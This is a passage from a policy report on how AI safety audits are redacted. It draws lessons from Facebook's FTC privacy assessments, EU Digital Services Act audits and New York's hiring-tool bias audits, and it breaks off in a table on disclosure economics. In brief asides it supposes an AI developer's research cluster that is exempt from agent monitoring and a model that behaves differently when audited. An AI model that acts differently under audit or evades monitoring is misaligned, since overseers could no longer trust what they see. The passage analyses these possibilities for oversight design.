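The public has also tended to see less of a review when the reviewers had deeper access. Anthropic made small redactions in 2025, when METR mostly read documents and asked questions. When METR and Redwood could read OpenAI's code, the public received a broad summary. When METR saw Anthropic's internal research data, the public received a heavily redacted report. This may simply be because reviewers with deeper access see more that companies want to keep confidential. If the pattern continues, embedded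 evaluators will learn much more about these companies than earlier reviewers did, but the public may not learn much more.

Many companies have had no such review. METR's *Updates* mentions eight companies that had published safety frameworks by February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have each been reviewed individually. Google DeepMind and Meta appear only in the four-company report, where readers mostly cannot tell the companies apart. Amazon, G42, Microsoft and xAI do not appear in any of METR's reviews.

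## What redacted privacy assessments revealed and missed

The reviews of AI companies are too recent for outsiders to know what their redactions hid. Facebook's privacy assessments go back to 2013, and some of the text missing from them has since become public. They also resembled the audits that Illinois will require, in that the company chose and paid an assessor to examine confidential systems, and the public could read only a redacted version.

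### What the FTC ordered in 2012

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about privacy. One charge concerned other companies' apps on its site, such as games and quizzes. A user could restrict a profile to "Only Friends", but any app that one of those friends used could still read much of it, including photos, birthday and status updates. The order, printed in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, forbade Facebook to misrepresent how it protected users' information. Facebook also had to get users' express consent before sharing private information beyond what their settings allowed, and to run a "comprehensive privacy program" with staff responsible for it, a risk assessment and regular tests.

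An independent professional had to assess this programme after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, but an FTC official had to approve the choice. Illinois requires no such approval for AI auditors. Facebook had to send the first assessment to the FTC, but later ones only if the FTC asked for them, and the order did not require it to publish any.

The FTC's order left the assessor little room to criticise. Each assessment had to "certify" that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that auditors use. The order did not specify what an assessor who disagreed should do. Without certification, Facebook would presumably have been in breach, so both the company and the firm it was paying had a strong reason to favour certification. The Illinois Act is better in this respect, because the auditor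 determines whether a developer has substantially complied.

The FTC expected a good deal from these assessments. In letters to members of the public, the FTC (2012) called them "biennial privacy audits". David Vladeck, who then ran its consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, were keeping the promises in their privacy policies. Megan Gray, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, quotes him in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018), the most detailed critique of what followed.

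### Nine criteria that Facebook wrote

Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to assess its privacy controls. PwC's first report covers August 2012 to February 2013. In the letter that accompanied it, Facebook (2013) wrote that thirteen people had worked on site for fifteen weeks and held more than 65 meetings. PwC concluded that the controls had operated effectively "in all material respects", but took no responsibility for whether Facebook complied with privacy laws.

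PwC judged Facebook's controls against nine assertions by Facebook's management, for example that Facebook had put someone in charge of privacy, trained its staff and chosen its service providers carefully. By 2015 Facebook had 61 controls to support these assertions. Vladeck had expected PwC to judge the controls against the promises in Facebook's privacy policy instead.

The assertion about apps shows why it matters who writes the criteria. Facebook asserted that it disclosed personal information to outside developers only for the purposes in its notice and with the user's "implicit or explicit consent". The FTC's order required express consent whenever sharing went beyond a user's settings. On its face, the criterion PwC applied to disclosures to developers was weaker than the order's requirement.

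Gray mainly objects to the use of attestation, the accounting term for an arrangement in which management makes a statement and chooses the criteria, and the assessor gives an opinion on the statement. She quotes a security expert who compares it to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the assessor confirms that the company cleared it. *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also distinguishes an audit against criteria set in advance from an assessment against a standard the company sets for itself.

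Attestation can work well if someone other than the assessed company writes the criteria, as in financial auditing. Gray accepts that a sufficiently detailed attestation would look much like an audit, but she complains that the published Facebook and Google assessments were vague and left out what mattered most. As far as she could tell, the assessors had not mapped where users' data went, checked whether users understood what they were agreeing to, or compared the companies' conduct with their executives' public promises. Google's first assessment covered a period in which the FTC was investigating it over tracking in the Safari browser, but the published text does not mention the case.

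Some of Gray's criticism goes too far. Facebook claimed to have used a detailed set of privacy principles developed by accountants as a guide for its criteria. Its assertions about notice, consent and retention repeat parts of those principles almost word for word, yet Gray writes that the criteria bear no resemblance to them. She also suggests that such assessments can be circular, with the assessor certifying a programme because management says it is good, but a finding that emerged later shows that PwC did more than that. Gray saw only the redacted versions, so she could not know which of the apparent omissions PwC had covered in the hidden pages. She also had some stake in the subject, having worked at the FTC and, by the time IAPP wrote about her study, at DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google on privacy.

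### What the black boxes covered

The public version of PwC's first report has 79 pages, but the FTC redacted almost everything on pages 21 to 76, which contained the controls, PwC's tests and the results. Most of the redactions have a code for the legal exemption the FTC relied on, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information. Readers can see the justification for these redactions, but not whether the missing text described a method for testing software or reported a failed test.

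Facebook had asked for these redactions. It argued that details of its strengths and "possible limitations" would help hackers, and that competitors could copy both its development process and PwC's testing methods. Facebook also mentioned in its letter that the report identified areas where controls could improve. IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future* repeats a 2013 press report in which Facebook said that the redacted part contained trade secrets and did not alter the auditor's findings.

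One of the redacted findings became public in the autumn of 2018. Facebook had let phone makers and other hardware companies read users' data to build Facebook features into their devices. PwC tested Facebook's arrangements with Microsoft and Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, and found "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether the two companies followed its rules on data. Facebook disclosed this finding in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). The FTC had redacted it from the public version of the report, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Fails to Police Device Makers’ Use of Personal Data*.

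By the tests described earlier, this was a bad redaction. Disclosing that Facebook rarely checked what phone makers did with users' data would have helped a hacker very little and revealed no trade secret. The FTC could have published the finding without the partners' names or PwC's method. The finding was also highly relevant to users because some device makers could retrieve information about users' friends, even friends who believed they had barred such sharing, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. Facebook said the order permitted this because Facebook treated the device makers as its own service providers.

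Yet Facebook said the redactions didn't alter the auditor's findings, and in one sense this was true, because PwC gave a clean opinion on the programme as a whole. In that sense, Facebook's statement had the same limit as METR's redaction statement and could not have alerted anyone to the problem with phone makers.

The FTC had less excuse than the public for missing the problem, because Facebook sent it both the complete report and a redacted version in April 2013. The regulator therefore had the finding for more than five years before Wyden made it public. If AI regulators receive full audit reports, someone will also have to read them and act on them.

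### Clean opinions around Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never dealt with the firm. An academic had collected the data in 2014 through a personality quiz that also gave access to the profiles of each quiz taker's friends. The FTC had described this way of obtaining friends' data in its 2012 complaint.

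The data collection fell within the period of PwC's second assessment, February 2013 to February 2015. Facebook learned in December 2015, during the period of the third assessment, that the academic had passed on the data. PwC gave a clean opinion in both assessments. PwC (2017) has the same structure as PwC (2015), with a description of the programme, an account of PwC's procedures and an opinion on management's assertion. According to the Associated Press's *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (2018), it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the misuse.

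The public could read the 2017 report only because the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, filed a freedom of information request after the scandal broke. EPIC (2018) puts the number of affected users at 87 million. EPIC lawyer Alan Butler asked in Fortune (2019) whether the redacted text contained an explanation or whether the audits themselves were flawed.

Redaction hid the problem with the phone makers from the public, but the assessment itself probably missed Cambridge Analytica. PwC's first report has a short, unredacted description of how Facebook looked for misuse by apps. Its two examples are user complaints and apps with broken privacy policy links. Neither check was likely to catch an academic who had a working privacy policy and later handed over a copy of the data. PwC could have tested both thoroughly and found that they worked as Facebook described.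 A careful reader in 2013 might have noticed that the description didn't mention tracking data after it left Facebook.

The FTC had doubts about the scope of the assessments, and in June 2015 and June 2017 it asked which of the companies Facebook had bought were included. In the replies, collected with Facebook (2015), PwC called Facebook "our client" and addressed its answer to the company, which forwarded it to the FTC. PwC also offered to speak to FTC staff. It explained that the assessment excluded companies that Facebook had bought but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. Facebook had bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, but redactions in the letters hide the names of most of the companies concerned.

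An FTC official had to ask these questions after PwC had finished two years of work, too late for the answers to change it. An AI regulator with the power to approve an auditor would do better to approve, at the same time, the list of systems and subsidiaries the audit will cover.

### What changed in 2019

According to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*, the US government alleged in July 2019 that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misrepresenting how far users could control their data, misrepresenting what it made available to others, and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. In each of its three reports, PwC had certified that the programme's controls were effective. No court decided whether the government or PwC was right, because Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order.

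The new order dealt with several of Gray's criticisms. The FTC (2019) announced that the assessor must base its conclusions on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, not primarily on what management asserts. The assessor must report to a new privacy committee of Facebook's board, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies, and faces personal civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely.

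The next assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, delivered its first report in June 2021. The redacted version, addressed to Facebook's chief privacy officer and board committee (Protiviti, 2021), reads very differently from PwC's. Protiviti wrote in its executive summary that "gaps and weaknesses" remained and that the programme needed substantial additional work, as MLex reported in *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Facebook's account was more positive, though both could be true. Protti (2021) wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement had already improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy.

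The new rules on evidence may explain Protiviti's frankness, but there are other possible explanations. The assessor had also changed, the programme was only months old, and criticism was safer once the FTC had publicly condemned the old programme.

The redactions improved less. The public learned that there were gaps, but the FTC removed the explanation of what they were. It even removed the number of documents Protiviti had reviewed, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. That figure could hardly help an intruder, and readers could have used it to judge how thorough the assessment was.

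In 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again. Its *Proposed Decision and Order* would bar the company from launching a new product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme had no material gaps. A finding of such gaps would then block new products, giving the company a much stronger reason to press for a clean report. The company disputed the FTC's power to impose such changes. The FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) lists a Commission decision on that power, but no final order by January 2025.

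### A certifier that skipped its checks

PwC did the work it described, but TRUSTe allegedly did not always do so. TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display and told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe had also let some clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. It settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process.

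A visitor to one of these sites saw the same seal whether TRUSTe had checked the site last month or three years earlier. The seal showed no date or findings, so it gave visitors no reason for suspicion. Even a short public summary is better than a seal if it gives the dates of the work and the name of the person who did it, because a client, an employee or a regulator can then contradict it. The FTC could act against TRUSTe because the company had promised to check sites at a specific frequency. A case against a certifier that promised only "ongoing" checks would have been harder to prove.

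### Four current designs

Newer privacy laws mostly require companies to write more, but publish little of it.

Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must write an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the planned use and its purpose, consider whether the use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out the safeguards. The organisation writes it itself, with advice from its data protection officer if it has one. It must consult the regulator only if the risk would still be high after the safeguards, although the regulator can demand the assessment at any time. EU data protection authorities recommend publishing at least a summary, but the law does not require it.

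If the imaginary AI developer had staff in the EU, it would probably need such an assessment for its monitor, which records what employees do. The assessment would deal with the employees' privacy, so it might well list the research cluster's exemption from monitoring as a privacy benefit.

This design requires companies to think before they act, which an audit two years later cannot do. But a company that judges its own safeguards adequate has to show its reasoning only if asked, so the companies that most overrate their safeguards are among the least likely to consult the regulator.

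California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, separate risk assessments from cybersecurity audits. A business that sells personal information, for example, must write a risk assessment. For activities that began before the rules took effect, it has until the end of 2027. By 1 April 2028 it must tell the state privacy agency how many assessments it has done and what kinds of information they covered, and an executive must attest to this under penalty of perjury. The agency or the Attorney General can then request the full assessments, and the business must supply them within 30 days.

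Businesses whose handling of data poses a significant security risk must also have yearly cybersecurity audits. The first reports are due on 1 April 2028 for businesses with revenue above $100 million, a year later for those between $50 million and $100 million, and in 2030 for smaller ones. The auditor may be an employee if sufficiently independent of the security team. As in the Facebook order of 2019, the auditor may not base findings primarily on management's assertions. The agency receives only a certificate that the business completed the audit, which does not include the results.

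Breach notification laws work differently, because they require organisations to disclose a specific event. California's, the first in the United States, took effect in 2003, and every state now has one. Under the GDPR, an organisation must report most breaches of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Victims can then change a password or watch their bank account without needing an auditor to explain what happened.

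But a company with terrible controls and no known breach has nothing to report. Facebook insisted in March 2018 that Cambridge Analytica was not a data breach, because users had given the quiz access and nobody had broken into Facebook's systems. The AI laws that require developers to report safety incidents have the same limitation. If an agent did something dangerous on the imaginary developer's unmonitored cluster, the company might never learn that it had an incident to report.

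| Design | Who does the checking | What the regulator receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR impact assessment | The organisation itself | The assessment, if high risk remains or on request | Nothing required |
| California risk assessment | The business itself | Numbers, categories and an attestation. The full text on request | Nothing required |
| California cybersecurity audit | An internal or outside auditor | A certificate of completion | Nothing required |
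| Breach notification | The organisation itself | A description of the event | A notice to the people affected |

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Facebook wrote the criteria for its own privacy assessment, and AI developers write the safety frameworks that Illinois auditors will check. One clear advantage of the Illinois arrangement is that the frameworks are public, so anyone can see how demanding they are before an auditor reports that a company met them. Facebook's nine assertions became public only with PwC's opinion, and the FTC redacted most of the 61 controls behind them.

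The arguments for secrecy are also similar, since Facebook's warning about hackers applies at least as strongly to a system that monitors AI agents. PwC's relationship with its client should worry anyone who expects a paid AI auditor to volunteer bad news to a regulator. PwC did find a weakness, so the arrangement did not make its work useless, but few people could read the document that recorded it.

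The comparison between privacy assessments and AI safety audits is weaker when it comes to harm. Privacy failures happen often and to particular people. The FTC could state in its complaint that about 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from reading their profiles before Facebook overrode their choice in 2009. A journalist with two Facebook accounts could test whether a privacy setting worked, but outsiders can't test whether an AI developer monitors all its internal agents. The disasters that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so auditors have few past failures to learn from when judging which controls matter. An AI model might also behave differently when it is being audited, a problem PwC didn't have with Facebook's database.

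Even in the privacy cases, most victims did not notice the harm themselves. Almost none of the 87 million people whose data reached Cambridge Analytica could have known until journalists reported it. But those reports came only eleven months after PwC signed its clean opinion in April 2017, and they prompted people to ask what the assessors had been checking. A mistaken opinion that an AI developer's controls are effective could go unquestioned for much longer, because an ineffective control looks like an effective one until something tests it.

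## Published audits of online platforms and hiring software

Unlike the Facebook order, two newer laws require companies to publish yearly audits of their technology. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose between job applicants. The DSA has led to long reports with many failing grades, but companies have published very few reports under the New York law.

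### How a platform audit works

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission designates by name. On 31 August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, for a total of 28, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web in response to prompts, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

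OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. The first audit reports for services designated in 2024 were due in late 2025, so ChatGPT's first report will probably not appear before late 2027. It will cover topics such as illegal content, elections and the protection of minors, but not whether OpenAI monitors its internal agents.

Article 37 of the DSA requires the audits, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

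1. The company chooses and pays an auditor. The auditor may not have sold it other services in the previous 12 months, take a fee that depends on the result, or serve it for more than ten years in a row.
2. The two sides agree in writing on scope, access and timetable, and attach the agreement to the final report.
3. The auditor tests every duty that applies to the service, aiming for reasonable assurance. The company must open its data, systems, staff and premises to the auditor, and may not interfere with the choice of samples.
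4. For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explains why no conclusion was possible. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.
5. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has one month to write an "audit implementation report". It must accept each recommendation or justify refusing it and propose another way to comply.
6. The company publishes the audit report within three months, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, along with its reply.

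Auditors delivered most of the first reports in late August 2024, and the deadline for publishing them came three months later. Agence Europe's *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports* (2024) reported on 26 November that the deadline applied to the 19 services the Commission had designated in April 2023.

The audits also cover voluntary codes of conduct a platform has signed, much as an Illinois audit will cover a developer's own safety framework.

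### Two versions of the report

Article 42 lets a company remove information from the published report if publishing it might disclose confidential information about the company or its users, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security, or harm users. The company must then send the complete report and its reasons for the removals to the European Commission and the national regulator in its home country, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. In its guidance, the Commission says the published reports must be "as complete as possible".

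Under this rule, the imaginary AI developer could remove the names of its research cluster and of the setting that turns off the monitor from the public version, but the regulator would still receive the full report. The EU's first ground for redaction, confidential information, is broader than any in the Illinois Act, so a platform in the EU can withhold more from the public than a developer in Illinois can.

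The EU rule is weaker in one respect, because the company has to explain its redactions only to the authorities, while a developer in Illinois has to describe and justify each redaction in the published text.

It is hard to say how much platforms have removed, because Zornetta's count and a later one by the accounting firm KPMG cover the auditors' conclusions, not the redactions. Some removals are plainly harmless. The published copy of X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) still has "CONFIDENTIAL" on its cover, and the name of the company's contact person is apparently missing from the first page of text. Removing the name protects an employee and withholds nothing readers need. Nobody seems to have checked whether the longer removals in other reports are equally harmless, and only officials have the complete texts needed to do so.

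A complete report helps the regulator that holds it, but may do little for anyone else for years. Outsiders can ask the European Commission for a copy, but they may not get one. In September 2024, someone who had sought a platform's risk assessment complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission was relying on a presumption that documents in its investigation files stay secret. The Ombudsman questioned this, reasoning that if the company had to publish a non-confidential version anyway, the Commission could presumably release part of the report.

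### Results since 2024

Accounting firms did most of the 19 first-round audits. EY did ten (Zornetta gives nine, but the clients she lists add up to ten), Deloitte did four and KPMG three. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. The table shows Zornetta's counts of the conclusions for five of the services, and the last row gives the totals for all 19.

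| Service | Complied | Partly complied | Did not comply | No verdict: Commission investigating | No verdict: too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Facebook | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| AliExpress | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Booking.com | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| All 19 services | 1,063 | 93 | 39 | 53 | 57 |

The services complied fully with about 81 per cent of the duties and fell short on 10 per cent. Auditors gave no verdict on the other 8 per cent. These figures are approximate because Zornetta's article also describes a failure at the clothing retailer Zalando that her table omits.

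KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives different figures for the same round: 72 per cent positive, 17 per cent positive with comments and 11 per cent negative. Only 3 per cent of conclusions in Zornetta's table are outright failures, but the two counts agree if KPMG left out the duties without a verdict and treated "partly complied" as negative. Partial compliance and outright failures together (93 plus 39) make up 11 per cent of the 1,195 duties with a verdict. The regulation has no "partly complied" grade, so Zornetta's table probably makes the platforms look better than their auditors' own conclusions did.

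In the second round, published in late 2025, KPMG counted 79 per cent positive conclusions, 15 per cent positive with comments and 6 per cent negative. Some of this improvement is probably real, since companies had a year to fix the problems the first auditors found. But the second round also included four new services, and KPMG itself audits platforms under the DSA, so it has some interest in the system looking effective. Negative conclusions rose from 15 to 43 per cent on one important duty, which requires platforms to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision.

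Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions to having the highest share of any service, perhaps partly because of how KPMG counted them. Wikipedia's second auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article, so a single problem could count several times.

The overall opinions are much less informative than the individual conclusions. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion, and the share was about the same in the first round. One failed duty is enough for a negative opinion, so a service that fails one of its 80 duties gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 17. Illinois's test of "substantial compliance" gives the auditor more room for judgement, but an auditor can also use it to excuse a serious failure. Publishing a conclusion on each duty solves both problems, since readers can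 see the failures and decide how much they matter.

Companies pay their DSA auditors, as Facebook paid PwC, yet these auditors often give negative opinions. One likely reason is that they must give a separate verdict on each duty in the law, whereas PwC certified a whole programme. Auditors may also be more willing to give a negative opinion because so many others do that it doesn't make them look unusually harsh.

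Reports from the third round were still coming out in early December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI had rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, but Pornhub again refused to introduce the checks, so the published audit exposed the disagreement without resolving it.

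### What the auditors found and missed

Some of the auditors did more than read policies. Zalando's auditor recalculated figures from the company's internal data and found that they differed from the published ones. LinkedIn's auditor could not verify a transparency report because the company had no record of how it had produced the figures. X refused to hold a live conversation about its content moderators' qualifications and language skills, and its auditor, FTI, recorded the refusal and gave a negative conclusion. An auditor of an AI company could report a similar refusal without revealing any secrets.

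Zornetta mainly criticises the Commission for not setting benchmarks, so that auditors often had to use the platforms' own. For example, platforms must send the Commission an explanation of each decision to restrict content "without undue delay". YouTube had set itself a limit of four days and missed it in 14 per cent of cases. If it had chosen two weeks, the same performance might have looked much better. During the consultation on the rules, large auditing firms warned that leaving the criteria to auditors would make results hard to compare and might weaken auditors' independence.

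Most auditors also relied heavily on the platforms' own documents and processes, and few compared one public disclosure with another. X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions against content that broke its terms. But the Commission's public database, which collects platforms' explanations of their moderation decisions, had no entry in which X reported using automation. X's auditor, FTI, still found that X fully complied with its duty to submit these explanations. Researchers noticed the mismatch using only public data, so an auditor with inside access could easily have checked for it.

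FTI also concluded that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the law requires, although the Commission had already accused X of withholding it. The accusation was not a final decision, but the disagreement shows that an auditor and a regulator can read the same duty very differently. In the second round, according to KPMG, X received no negative conclusion on any single duty. That December, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's public archive of advertisements lacked essential data. The fine and the audit may concern different periods, so the fine doesn't prove that the auditor was wrong.

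Auditors often declined to judge duties that the Commission was investigating, so readers learned least about some of the regulator's main concerns. Auditors also handled these investigations inconsistently. In the second round, X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. If AI auditors also decline to judge matters under investigation, a government investigation into a developer's internal monitoring could remove monitoring from that year's audit. It would be better for auditors to publish the facts and leave the legal conclusion open.

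Passing an audit also means less than users might suppose. Scott and Jahangir point out that the documents do not show whether companies keep people safe online. The *Civil society statement on meaningful transparency of risk assessments* (2024), which the Center for Democracy and Technology published around the time of the first reports, asks for enough detail to tell whether the assessments had changed how platforms design their services or were merely a "tick box" exercise.

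### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is much narrower. An employer in the city may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

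The city's rules require the summary to give the date of the audit, the date the employer began using the tool, and the source of the data. It must also state how many people the auditor could not categorize because their sex, race or ethnicity was unknown. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, it must give the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio.

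The impact ratio compares each group with the group that the tool selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants for interviews. The numbers here are invented, and a real summary would include more racial and ethnic groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
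| Men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 140 | 28% | 0.93 |
| White | 800 | 240 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.83 |
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool looks acceptable by sex and by race, but the last row shows that it selects Black women much less often than anyone else. An employer that could choose what to publish might include only the first four rows. Readers should still be cautious about a gap based on only 100 people, since selecting four more Black women would have raised their ratio to 0.8.

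If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.67 as long as the employer publishes the figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or check whether the tool picks good employees.

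The table consists of counts and rates, none of which would help a competitor copy the software, so there is hardly anything to redact. Parts of an AI safety audit could take the same form.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The law's weakness is that few employers seem to publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a hiring tool.

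The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software. Others may have decided that theirs did not count, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers make that judgement themselves and do not have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach.

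Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law did not cover it, because an applicant could use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The city's fine for a first violation, by contrast, is at most $500. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

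New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, reported that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, operators sent three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools to the wrong place. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

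The auditors called these cases potential violations, so the true number may be lower, but the gap still suggests that the department was missing many violations. Waiting for complaints works especially poorly here because applicants rejected by a tool may never learn that the employer used one. It would work even worse for AI safety audits, since the public has no contact with a developer's internal systems.

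### What an AI audit law could copy

The easiest rule to copy is the EU's requirement that companies send regulators the complete report, with a reason for each removal from the public version. An official could then notice an improper redaction without already suspecting one. The Facebook case suggests that regulators also need staff with time to compare the two versions.

Local Law 144 shows the value of specifying what a summary must contain. For the imaginary developer's claim about monitoring, a law could require the summary to give the number of sessions in each cluster's own log, the number that reached the monitor, the dates, and a list of anything the auditor could not examine. The developer could call the clusters A, B and C, but it could not use an average to hide an unmonitored cluster. These requirements would go out of date as the technology changed, so legislators should leave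 the details to rules that a regulator can revise. The EU did this with its delegated regulation, although the regulation left out the benchmarks that would have been most useful.

The reports should also be in one place. Platforms publish DSA reports on their own websites, so Scott and Jahangir's publication, *Tech Policy Press*, built a searchable library of them. The library has errors in tables and scanned pages, and its search finds only exact words, so readers can miss relevant passages. Outsiders also can't collect a report that a company has taken down. The European Commission, which links to platforms' transparency reports (separate documents from the audits), warns that not every service keeps its old ones online. A regulator that already receives every report could publish the public versions permanently at little extra cost.

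The public also needs to be able to tell when a required report is missing. KPMG could name Temu and XNXX as the two designated services with no published audit by December 2025 because the Commission publishes a list of the services that owe one. The Bulgarian news site Fakti reports that the Commission later fined Temu €200 million over its assessment of the risks from illegal products, not over the missing audit. New York City has no such list of employers, and the Illinois Act's thresholds depend partly on computing power, which a developer may never have disclosed. A regulator could require every developer that might be near the thresholds to file either an audit report or a signed statement explaining why it does not owe one. If the statement turned out to be false, the regulator could pursue the developer over that specific claim.

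## How to read a redacted audit summary

A journalist, investor, business customer or legislator usually has only the public version of an AI audit, and has to decide how much to infer from what it leaves out. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows how good a product is and chooses what to tell buyers. Their models are much simpler than an AI audit, but they help explain when silence is suspicious.

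### Why buyers assume the worst

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a closed box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. A seller with three apples could say "at least three" and charge more than a silent seller, so buyers should assume that a silent seller's box is empty. By the same reasoning, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Sellers know that buyers think this way, so they do best to reveal the exact number, a result economists call unravelling.

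If the imaginary developer wrote that its monitor received "more than 80 per cent" of internal sessions, a reader following this logic would assume a figure only slightly above 80, because a company with 95 per cent would have written "more than 90". Adjectives, such as "robust" in "robust monitoring", deserve even less credit because they are too vague to verify easily. Grossman makes this point about a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and he treats a claim that the seller won't guarantee as equivalent to silence.

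Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. Buyers respond with what he calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything. This works only if buyers can tell that he is withholding something. Readers of an audit summary can tell when a passage is blacked out, but not when the company leaves out a finding without marking the gap.

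Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts, like readers of a short summary. The salesman then reports the most favourable facts, and buyers assume that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer has eight comparable test results and publishes three: 99, 97 and 94 per cent. A reader should assume that the other five are no higher than 94 per cent, but can't tell how low they are.

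### When silence has an innocent explanation

In the apple example, the seller loses nothing by disclosing the number. But a company that publishes how its monitor works may help intruders and competitors, so even a company with a good monitor might prefer to say nothing. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia analysed what happens when disclosure has a fixed cost.

Suppose an auditor gives each company's monitoring a score, and readers know only that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Publishing the score costs a company *c* points, in the sense that a company with a score of 70 ends up with the benefit of 70 − *c*. Companies with scores below some threshold *t* stay silent. Their average score is *t*/2, so this is the score that sensible readers will give to any silent company. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

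*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

| Cost of publishing | Scores that stay hidden | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
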